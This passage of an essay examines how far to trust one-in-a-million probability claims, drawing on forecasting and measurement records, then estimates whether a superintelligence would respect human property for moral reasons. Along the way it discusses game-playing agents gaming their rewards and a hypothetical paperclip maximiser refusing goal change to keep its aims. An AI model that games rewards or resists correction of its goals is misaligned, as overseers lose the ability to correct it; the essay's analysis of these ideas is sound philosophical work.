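The experts beat a group of undergraduates but barely beat the rule of giving every outcome a one in three chance. Tetlock found that experts who applied one big idea to everything, whom he called hedgehogs, did worse than foxes, who pieced together many small ones. When an event surprised them, foxes changed their credences by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, and hedgehogs by 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed theirs in the wrong direction. A person who rules out an outcome because of one theory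 is reasoning like a hedgehog, at least about that outcome.

Tetlock chose questions whose answers were in doubt, so we shouldn't expect 15% of all outcomes judged impossible to happen. But whether a superintelligence would have moral reasons to respect property is also in doubt.

### Measurements that miss

Physicists usually publish a measurement with a standard error, which indicates how far off it is likely to be. If errors follow a bell curve, only about 2% of new and better results should fall more than 2.3 standard errors from the old one. In 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff reviewed the history of constants such as the speed of light and found that far more than 2% did. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report the share Henrion and Fischhoff found as 10 to 40%.

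A later reprint of the study, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, begins with two examples. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was three standard errors off because he relied on a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well until 1973, but more accurate ones since then have differed from their average by about seven standard errors. On a bell curve, the chance of a difference that large is about one in 400 billion. Although the first six agreed, they may all have shared the same error.

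Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, did this on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For two measurements *x*₁ and *x*₂ of the same thing, with standard errors *u*₁ and *u*₂, the size of the disagreement is

$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}}$$

The table gives the share of disagreements larger than 3, 5 and 10.

| | z above 3 | z above 5 | z above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
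| Medicine | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Bell curve | 0.27% | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 7 × 10²² |

The middle column is the closest available test of one-in-a-million claims. Under a bell curve, a disagreement above 5 should happen about once in 1.8 million comparisons, but it happened in at least one in 50. Even for stable particles, which are easier to study, the rate was 0.7%, about 12,000 times the rate a bell curve predicts.

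The comparisons between laboratories came out worst, although they have no publication bias. In these studies, many laboratories measure the same sample without knowing what answer to expect. Results in other fields may agree better partly because researchers stop looking for mistakes once they get the expected answer.

The chance of a large error also falls slowly as the error gets larger. In particle physics, disagreements of more than 10 standard deviations were only about six times rarer than those of more than 5. This makes the bell-curve formula for safety margins less reliable. The formula gives an error of six standard deviations a chance of about one in a billion, but the chance would be around 1% if errors in a physical calculation had tails as heavy as the ones Bailey found.

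Forecasts can be worse than measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe nearly 400 projections of American energy demand in 1990, made three to seven years ahead. The errors fit a curve on which almost half of projections miss by more than two standard deviations, compared with 5% on a bell curve.

None of these people were careless, and most had data and well-tested theories. Informal arguments about superintelligence have neither, so they probably fail at least as often.

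### The existential risk tournament

The most relevant record for AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. From June to October 2022, it asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent results in earlier forecasting contests) to estimate the chance of various disasters. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster 1%.

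Individual forecasts varied enormously around the medians. The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Both forecasters had a record of accuracy on ordinary questions, but at least one of their estimates was off by a factor of more than 300,000, whatever the right probability is.

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. In July of that year AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had also given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models reached on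 three tests, while the experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

About one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen, so a single one is not a serious failure. The four AI results also had a common cause, because AI improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one mistake than to four. The forecasters did not underestimate change in general, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

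The check also provides some evidence that answering "no" is usually right. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. But the tournament's 38 questions are far too few to show whether the right probability for such an event is 1% or one in a million.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on short-term questions and long-term estimates, so short-term accuracy gives little guidance about whose long-term estimates to trust.

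### Asking for very small numbers

In a survey that accompanied the tournament, members of the public put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When respondents were asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events, the median answer was 1 in 30 million. The change in wording lowered the answer by a factor of 1.5 million. The examples may have mattered more than the switch to odds, but either way, these people did not have a stable number in mind. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, and added that forecasting low probabilities "is very little studied".

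Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains why estimates of very low probabilities are unstable. People mostly treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but they give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Morris and the institute proposed asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, and testing forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probability. In its 2025 review, the institute still listed better methods for low probabilities among its future work.

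Scoring is another obstacle. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event given 1% fails to happen, the penalty is 0.0001. For one in a million it is practically zero. If the event does happen, the penalties are 0.98 and 1.00. A forecaster can therefore add four zeros at almost no risk. A logarithmic score is much stricter:

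$$-\log_2 0.01 \approx 6.6 \qquad\qquad -\log_2 0.000001 \approx 19.9$$

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but clueless about the coin flips gets a worse Brier score than one who is clueless about the rare events but much better than chance on the coin flips. People who use the Brier score to train themselves therefore have little reason to get good at small probabilities.

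Estimates of small probabilities can still be useful. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that in a study of geopolitical forecasts, precise numbers improved accuracy most for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. Computer scientists also have ways to estimate how often a language model will produce a rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks such a probability into a chain of larger conditional ones and introduces a score designed for rare events. But anyone can check an estimate about a language model by running the model many times, and nobody can repeat the arrival of superintelligence to check a forecast about it.

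### Moonshine

Collections of failed predictions often include Kelvin, and almost always include Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first reactor was running in Chicago nine years later.

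Rutherford's arithmetic was right for protons, which experimenters fired at nuclei to split them. Nuclei repel protons, so nearly all of them missed, and the misses used far more energy than the few hits released. His mistake was to assume that every other method would be as wasteful. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932, have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a nucleus that absorbs one neutron releases two, the reaction can keep itself going.

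Other popular examples are Auguste Comte and the astronomer Simon Newcomb. Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of. Newcomb was still arguing that flying machines were hopeless in the autumn of 1903, weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

People remember claims like Kelvin's because they failed, and forget similar claims that held up. Few people remember, for example, that in 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems: squaring the circle, trisecting the angle and doubling the cube. All four refusals have held up for 250 years, and mathematicians later proved the three geometrical tasks impossible with ruler and compass. We can't work out how often such claims fail from a list of 20 famous failures, because we don't know whether people made 40 claims of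 that kind or 40,000.

A useful list would contain claims of impossibility that competent people disputed at the time, and how each turned out. Counting every claim of impossibility would not help, because the count would include claims nobody ever doubted. Tetlock's 15% is probably the closest substitute, though elections are very different from physics.

### Alexander and Komponisto

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought the argument of Ord and colleagues to LessWrong in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander 2010). He applies it to an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, which is far more certainty than anyone should take from a model.

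In 2015 Alexander used this against people who dismissed AI risk. "Stop Adding Zeroes" answered a journalist who had suggested that the chance of a donation preventing an AI catastrophe might be as low as about 10⁻⁶⁷. "On Overconfidence" responded to people who complained that an online calculator wouldn't let them enter a chance of dangerous AI below 0.01%. Another zero is easy to type but means claiming ten times as much certainty, and Alexander thought these people had no idea how strong a claim they were making.

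The LessWrong user Komponisto had defended the other side in a January 2010 post, "Advancing Certainty", and did so again in the comments on Alexander's post. Komponisto had studied the case of Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court had convicted of murder, and put the probability that she was guilty at 0.001. Other users called this too confident without discussing the evidence. Komponisto complained that they treated 0.001 as too extreme whatever a person knew.

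Komponisto is right that no number is too extreme in itself. A ticket for the American lottery Powerball has a 1 in 292 million chance of winning the jackpot, and anyone who rounds that up to 1% out of humility will waste a lot of money. Doubt about the argument behind this probability doesn't raise it, even though the argument can fail. Eddie Tipton, who was in charge of information security for a group of American lotteries, secretly programmed their random number generators so that he could predict some of the draws. But a rigged draw is no more likely to favour an ordinary player's ticket than a fair one. That player's chance is still about 1 in 292 million if the argument fails, so P(not A) hardly matters.

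Lotteries are a poor model for arguments about superintelligence because a ticket is one of 292 million combinations, with nothing to single it out. Moral conviction is one of a handful of reasons people commonly suggest for why a powerful agent might leave others' property alone. If the arguments against it fail, it is still one of that handful rather than one possibility among millions.

The Knox case is weak evidence for Komponisto. Italy's highest court definitively acquitted her in 2015, but someone who had given a 5% chance of guilt would have expected that almost as strongly as someone who had given 0.1%. Alexander's evidence was just as weak. In the same discussion, he mentioned missing two out of ten quiz questions when he had been 96% sure of each answer. A perfectly calibrated person would miss at least two about 6% of the time.

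Another commenter made a better suggestion, to ask whether people can tell obvious cases from contested ones. With a calculator, almost anyone could sort the first thousand odd numbers into primes and non-primes with at most one mistake. A person who gives extreme credences only in cases like that may be well calibrated. By this test, the commenter's outcome shouldn't get an extreme credence, because people dispute how strong the arguments against it are.

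### When informed people disagree

In a 2017 essay defending epistemic modesty, Gregory Lewis argued that people should give their own opinion no more weight than the opinion of anyone equally well placed to judge. On this view, if Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely and Beatrice thinks it is 40% likely, and neither has reason to think they are the better judge, both should move to 60%.

For tiny probabilities, the effect depends heavily on how one combines the opinions. Suppose nine of ten equally competent people give an outcome a probability of one in a million and the other gives it 5%. The average is 0.5%, but the median is still one in a million. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the tenth root of their product, is about three in a million.

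Forecasters often use the geometric mean when people have seen similar evidence and differ mainly because of noise, but a single estimate of 0 makes the result 0 whatever the other estimates are. The ordinary average suits cases where one of the ten has understood the problem correctly and nobody knows which one. A dispute over whether an argument is sound seems closer to that. The nine can give the tenth less weight than themselves, but to stay near one in a million they would have to put the chance that the tenth is the one who is right at well below 1 in 50,000.

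One problem with modesty is that it can count the same opinion twice. Suppose Beatrice thinks 40%, hears someone else say 80%, and moves to the average, 60%. Charlie, who independently thinks 40%, hears 80% and 60%, averages them with his own figure, and gets 60%. The average of the three original opinions is 53%. Lewis suggested that people keep their own estimate separate from the one they reach after considering other people's opinions, and tell others the first.

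Yudkowsky objects that whole professions can have bad incentives, and that a careful outsider can sometimes see this and do better. Lewis replied that the outsider must also recognise such cases reliably, which would take a track record rather than a few successes. Many philosophers reject strong modesty as well, so a modest person should have doubts about modesty. But the larger probability accounts for most of the final estimate, as it does with doubt about the method of Ord and colleagues. Someone who gives the average of 0.5% only a 10% chance of being the right answer, and otherwise sticks to one in a million, still ends up at about 0.05%.

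Many inventors sincerely believe in their perpetual motion machines, and physicists are right to ignore them because they can identify the inventors' mistake, usually in some detail. But dissent should raise a low credence a lot when it comes from people who know the arguments well and nobody can identify their mistake.

People seldom take Lewis's advice. The tournament paid participants for persuading each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had changed the other's views much.

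### What it takes to go lower

Going by these records, even great confidence in an argument doesn't justify putting its chance of being wrong below a few per cent. To give the outcome a probability as low as 1 in 1,000, a person also needs a reason to think it unlikely if the argument is wrong. If the argument has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the outcome would then have a 5% chance of happening, its overall probability is 1 in 1,000. To support the 2%, a person has to show that capable critics have tried and failed to refute the argument, and explain why the informed people who still reject it are mistaken. The 5% needs separate evidence that doesn't depend on the argument's premises.

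A probability below one in a million is easiest to justify in cases like the lottery, where a person can count the possibilities and show that an error in the argument wouldn't favour the outcome. In pure mathematics, a computer-checked proof may be enough if experts have also checked that it proves the right statement. Most other claims need several arguments that are unlikely to fail together, like those for the safety of the LHC. Two arguments would justify a probability of one in a million if each had at most a 1% chance of being wrong, even if the other had failed, and the outcome had at most a 1% chance if both were wrong.

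The person should also give roughly the same answer whether the question asks for odds, a percentage or a comparison. Lightning kills about 20 of some 340 million Americans a year, so the chance that it will kill a particular American, such as a neighbour, in the next 17 years is roughly one in a million. Anyone who gives that probability to a claim about superintelligence should be as surprised to find the claim true as to hear that lightning had killed the neighbour in that time.

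## Would morality make a superintelligence respect property?

The LessWrong commenter gave one in a million to a superintelligence that leaves human property alone because it has worked out, from objective moral principles, that this is right. Four claims have to be true for that to happen:

- There are objective moral truths.
- A superintelligence would find them.
- It would act on them, whatever goals its developers had trained it to have.
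- They require it to leave existing human holdings alone.

If each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, the chance of the whole route is

$$P(\text{truths})\;P(\text{found} \mid \text{truths})\;P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{found})\;P(\text{protect property} \mid \text{acted on})$$

The estimates used below (50%, 80%, 2% and 10%) are illustrations, and people who know the subject could reasonably choose others. Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors, so the result can only be rough.

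### Are there objective moral truths?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims, such as "torturing people for fun is wrong", are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny this. Some of them think moral claims express attitudes instead of stating facts, and others think all moral claims are false.

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers) collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) reports 65% support for realism among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is.

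Not every kind of moral realism supports the moral route. On a more detailed question, 27% leaned towards non-naturalism, in which moral truths are special facts that science can't discover. Another 32% leaned towards naturalist realism, in which they are ordinary facts about the world. If "good" means "promotes human welfare", as some naturalists think, a machine could know everything about goodness without caring about it. A further 21% leaned towards constructivism, in which moral truths come from what rational agents would agree on. Many constructivists don't call themselves realists, but principles that every rational agent must accept would fit the commenter's scenario well. Philosophers probably also understood the question in different ways, according to *I think there's enormous variation in what people mean by "moral realism"*, so the 62% probably don't all hold the same view.

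One argument for moral realism is that people's moral views seem to converge. The philosopher Michael Huemer points out that very different cultures have moved towards liberal values, and thinks the best explanation is that they are discovering moral truths. Nathan Cofnas replies that self-interest explains the change better. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, objects that self-interest might itself lead people towards moral truths.

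Moral disagreement is evidence against moral realism. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Many philosophers argue that if such disagreements exist, realism is false. Nobody has assembled a group of people who meet these conditions, so it is hard to tell whether they do.

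A 50% probability that moral realism is true is somewhat lower than the share of philosophers who are moral realists. Someone who thinks realism is confused might say 20%, but saying 1% would mean being almost certain that most people who study the question are wrong.

### Would a superintelligence find them?

A superintelligence is by definition better than people in practically every field, presumably including moral philosophy. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at it. People also reason less well about morality because they get tired, are loyal to their own group and have a strong personal stake in the answer.

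A superintelligence might still fail to learn moral truths. They might exist and be impossible to know, although Dung notes that this view plays only a minor role in current debates. No experiment would show whether breaking a promise is wrong, so a clever mind could keep improving its theory without getting any closer to the truth. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) also allows that fully understanding moral facts might take some faculty that an extremely intelligent agent lacks. A machine that had never suffered might be missing something about why suffering is bad. An AI would certainly learn what people believe about right and wrong, because it would need to predict them, but that is knowledge of opinions, not of moral truths. An estimate of 80% allows for these possibilities.

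### The orthogonality thesis

Most of the commenter's confidence probably comes from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent agent can want something that seems pointless to everyone else. The usual example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

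The word "almost" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system can't have a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits David Hume's theory of motivation, in which beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Someone who believes there is water in a glass will drink it only if they also want to drink. If Hume was right, believing that theft is wrong would have no effect on a superintelligence unless it also wanted to avoid doing wrong. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

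Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, some possible agent makes paperclips because it wants them, since it is possible to work out how to make a lot of them. In the strong form, this agent doesn't have to be complicated, inefficient or unable to examine itself. Suppose that aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty planning how to make more, and they would still remember to eat, do research and repair the factories. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning without being paid.

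This is a good argument, and it completely rules out one view, which Yudkowsky calls universalist moral internalism. On that view, anything that understands what is right must be motivated to do it. The view is false if even one possible agent could understand morality perfectly and still go on making paperclips.

The commenter's figure requires much more. The thesis is roughly that

$$\forall i\;\forall g\;\exists\,\text{a possible agent with intelligence } i \text{ and final goal } g$$

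with a few exceptions, while the commenter needs

$$P(\text{acts on moral truths} \mid \text{a superintelligence that people actually build}) \approx 0$$

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Some people are born unable to feel pain, so being human doesn't guarantee feeling pain, but a dentist still shouldn't assume that the next patient can do without an anaesthetic.

Bostrom explains in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard. Yudkowsky describes it as a claim that "there exists at least one possible agent" of a given type, which needn't hold for every way of constructing agents. The thesis also implies that kind superintelligences are possible.

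Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and any claim that no mind has some trait has that many chances to be false. This again supports the claim that a superintelligence could disregard property. It would also support a low probability that a superintelligence would respect property if developers picked minds at random from all of these, but they don't.

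### How AIs get their goals

To get from the orthogonality thesis to a low probability, the commenter must also assume that an AI's final goals come from its training and that nothing it later learns about morality will change them.

There is some evidence for this. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, and training adjusts the system until it scores well. Dung points out that a system can become excellent at maximising almost any reward function, including a silly one. Some programs for playing video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. Becoming very good at this didn't lead them to play properly.

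An agent also has a reason to keep its goals. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that taking it would lead to deaths. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become kind, since a kinder version would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that adopts keeping its commitments as a final goal so that others will trust it.

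Neither argument comes close to a proof. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, and whether the point applies to systems that learn in other ways. The Gandhi argument assumes an agent that already knows exactly what it wants.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a paperclip-maximising superintelligence is possible but rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. When people's intelligence and goals diverge that far, he writes in a passage quoted in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, "there was normally some effort spent prying them apart". According to Dung, Aaronson has also pointed out that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. This is weak evidence. The Nobel-winning physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark were enthusiastic Nazis, and many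 other scientists could not support the regime because it was persecuting them. *Arguing orthogonality published form* gives other examples of very intelligent people whose intelligence seems to have had little effect on their ethics.

Aaronson's point applies better to an AI that learns from human writing to have ordinary scruples about stealing. It would respect property for moral reasons, but it would have copied those reasons from people, whereas the commenter meant an AI that derives them from objective principles. Developers could also deliberately train an AI to look for moral truths and follow them. Anyone who counts these cases as part of the moral route should give it a much higher probability than the commenter did.

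### Knowing what is right and doing it

Motivational internalists believe that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated, at least a little, to do it. Externalists think that a person can make the judgement and not care. In the PhilPapers survey, 41% of respondents favoured internalism and 39% favoured externalism.

In 2018 the mathematician Olle Häggström combined moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, with internalism, the view that judging something to be right brings a motive to do it. If both views are correct and moral truths can be known, a superintelligence will know them and be motivated to do what is right.

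Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction of what moral knowledge will do to a mind. A professor of moral philosophy might publish excellent papers and give wise advice, yet feel no inclination to behave well. Strong internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong, because they think the professor uses the words without meaning them. Dung remarks that it "is not comforting" that they would say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong while turning everyone into paperclips.

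This reply seems right, and it means that the commenter can estimate the probability without settling the dispute between externalists and internalists. Suppose that a superintelligence has an 80% chance of mastering everything a perfect moral philosopher could write down and, if it does, a 2% chance of caring. An externalist multiplies the two and gets 1.6%. A strong internalist would say that it has only a 1.6% chance of truly finding the moral truths but is certain to care if it does, which also gives 1.6%.

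Motivation can also be too weak to change what someone does. Plenty of people believe they ought to give more to charity and feel some inclination to do it, but keep the money. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or fully rational, and a superintelligence may be neither.

### Philosophers who expect better behaviour

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. The machine they fear will escape human control has general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. General intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop, and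 Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't.

Dung answers that an agent may be able to change its goal but have no motive to do so. A paperclip maximiser could argue well that paperclips are pointless and still keep making them. People do revise their goals, but Dung suggests that their most basic drives stay fixed. Arguments don't stop people from wanting to breathe, for example.

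That is convincing if the superintelligence has one clear final goal, but training may not produce such a goal. It might leave an AI with many vague aims that conflict, as people's do, and the AI would then have to reflect on them to decide what to do.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, bases an argument on the vagueness of goals. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague to program. It leaves open whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it could never hold any paper because all the paper has become paperclips. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the AI has to work out what its goal is. It can't test its answers against a deeper goal, because that deeper goal would then be its real final goal. Petersen thinks it would instead look for the most coherent way to fit its aims and beliefs together.

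An AI program can copy and divide itself, so it would see no sharp line between its own future goals and those of its successors. Nor would it see one between its goals and those of the people who made it, or between their goals and everyone else's. Petersen suggests that ethical reasoning more or less consists of making all these goals cohere.

The weakest step seems to be from the AI's goals to its makers' goals. Many people know exactly what their parents wanted them to become and still become something else. Petersen also concedes that the argument fails if a simple, precisely defined goal is enough for a superintelligence, and gives "about a 30% chance" that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. If an ethical superintelligence had a 10% chance of protecting property, the probability that morality would protect property in this way would be 3%, which is 30,000 times the commenter's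 figure.

More recent work is divided. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, think it more likely that only some people with power will come to hold the right moral view and be motivated to act on it, and that those few will have to trade with everyone else. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a moral agent will align itself with objective values whatever its designers want, although she expects this to fail if people try to control it by force. But a moral agent is usually defined as something that can act for moral reasons, so the hard question is whether a superintelligence would be one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story "highly unrealistic" because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This claim is about the AIs that people are likely to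 build, so it can be true even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

A 2% chance that a superintelligence would act on moral truths is a sceptical estimate by these philosophers' standards. Someone could reach it by giving a 10% chance that arguments like theirs are broadly right, and a 20% chance that, if so, a superintelligence would follow morality even when this severely hindered its other aims.

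### Would moral truths protect what people own?

A superintelligence could follow objective moral principles perfectly and still take people's property, because many moral theories don't give much weight to who owns what now.

John Locke made the classic case for natural property rights in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that people own themselves, and therefore their labour. Someone who picks wild apples or ploughs unclaimed land makes it theirs by mixing their labour with it, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Because these rights don't come from governments, a change of government doesn't cancel them, and presumably the arrival of a superintelligence wouldn't either.

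Robert Nozick similarly argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received from someone who was entitled to it, however unequal the result. Suppose everyone has an equal share, and a million people each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain is now $250,000 richer, and Nozick sees no injustice to correct.

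Natural rights are the most promising moral reason for a superintelligence to respect property, but they protect existing holdings less well than they seem to. Nozick also wanted people to correct past injustices, and conquerors have taken much of the world's land. A superintelligence with good records might give back much of North America. Untouched galaxies would go to whoever first works on them, probably AIs. And if an AI can own its labour, a company that claims to own the AI looks rather like a slaveholder, so shares in AI companies might be the first property a superintelligence would stop respecting.

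Hume thought that property exists only by convention. Goods are scarce and people are only moderately generous, so everyone gains if each person leaves other people's possessions alone. Rules about property can develop without any promises, just as two people rowing a boat fall into the same rhythm. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but far too weak to resist them, as humans would be next to a superintelligence. He concluded that people ought to treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could have no property.

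Other theories favour redistribution. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, and often assume that a person's well-being *u* rises with the logarithm of their wealth *w*:

$$u(w) = \ln w \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{du}{dw} = \frac{1}{w}$$

An extra dollar then does a thousand times as much good for someone with $1,000 as for someone with $1 million. Utilitarians have usually accepted private property anyway, partly because people work harder when they can keep what they earn, but this reason disappears if machines do the work. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities in wealth are just only if they benefit the worst off, and private ownership of a galaxy would be hard to justify on that basis. Nozick objected that utilitarianism would give everything to a "utility monster", a being that gets far more out of any resource than anyone else does, and a superintelligence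 might be one or build one.

In the PhilPapers survey question on political philosophy, 44% of respondents leaned towards egalitarianism, 27% towards communitarianism and 13% towards libertarianism. People who aren't libertarians also object to theft, and few egalitarians want to confiscate everyone's savings.

A superintelligence that could use the rest of the universe would also hardly need the property people already own, and taking it would cause distress for very little gain. Even a moral theory that gives human welfare only a small weight might therefore imply that people should keep what they have. It might also imply that property should move from rich people to poor ones, which would still leave it in human hands. Someone who finds this persuasive could put the probability at 40%, while someone who expects moral truths to be more demanding could reasonably say 10%.

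### Multiplying the four claims

With these estimates, the moral route comes to

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.0008$$

or 1 in 1,250, which is 800 times the commenter's figure. The table shows what happens when one estimate changes and the other three stay the same.

| Claim | Estimate | Reasonable range | Result over that range | Needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths | 50% | 25 to 75% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 830 | 1 in 1,600 |
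| A superintelligence finds them | 80% | 40 to 95% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 1,000 |
| It acts on them | 2% | 0.1 to 20% | 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 125 | 1 in 40,000 |
| They protect existing holdings | 10% | 1 to 40% | 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 310 | 1 in 8,000 |

Changing the probability of moral realism within its range changes the result by a factor of about three at most. Nearly all the variation in the result comes from whether a superintelligence would act on moral truths and whether those truths would protect property. Changing only one figure within its range doesn't bring the result down to one in a million. Using the lowest figure for all four claims does, while using the highest for all four gives about 1 in 18.

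The commenter's arguments seem to be aimed at the idea that a superintelligence would act on moral truths, so that is the natural place to look for a factor of 800. A large experiment might justify a probability of 1 in 40,000. Developers could train many capable AIs to have arbitrary goals, let them study ethics for as long as they liked, and see whether any gave up those goals to act on moral truths. By Laplace's formula, it would take 39,998 trials in which none did, and the developers would still have to show that the result carries over to a superintelligence. A theory of how training produces goals might also justify that probability, if it could predict the goals in advance and had already survived many tests.

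The orthogonality thesis and the size of the space of minds would not justify a probability as low as 1 in 40,000, since both concern only which agents are possible. Agreement among experts on AI risk is better evidence, but still not strong enough. Yudkowsky writes that he knows of nobody familiar with the advanced arguments who still defends universalist moral internalism. But people who found those arguments unconvincing may have been less likely to keep studying them. A superintelligence could also act on moral truths even if that doctrine is false.

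More theoretical arguments might not help much either. Hume's theory of motivation, the Gandhi argument and Dung's reply to Müller and Cannon all treat an agent's goals as separate from its beliefs, and the last two also assume that those goals are definite. Petersen suspects there may be no sharp line between beliefs and desires. If he is right about the AIs that people build, all three arguments could fail together. Someone who gives that a 1% chance, and gives a superintelligence a 10% chance of acting on moral truths if it happens, has to give this claim a probability of at least 1 in 1,000.

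One could also spread the factor of 800 over all four claims by dividing each estimate by about 5.3, which gives about 9% for moral truths, 15% for finding them, 0.4% for acting on them and 2% for protecting property. None of these looks absurd alone, but 9% is very low for a view that most philosophers hold, and anyone who adjusts every estimate in the same direction should suspect that they chose the conclusion first.

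### What the commenter could say

The commenter's best defence is probably that "property" here means shares in AI companies, which the thread was about. The chance that objective morality requires a superintelligence to divide the universe according to a company's share register is surely far below 10%. If it is 1 in 8,000 and every other estimate stays the same, the product is exactly one in a million. But the commenter wrote about a superintelligence "respecting property rights", which is broader and includes leaving people their homes.

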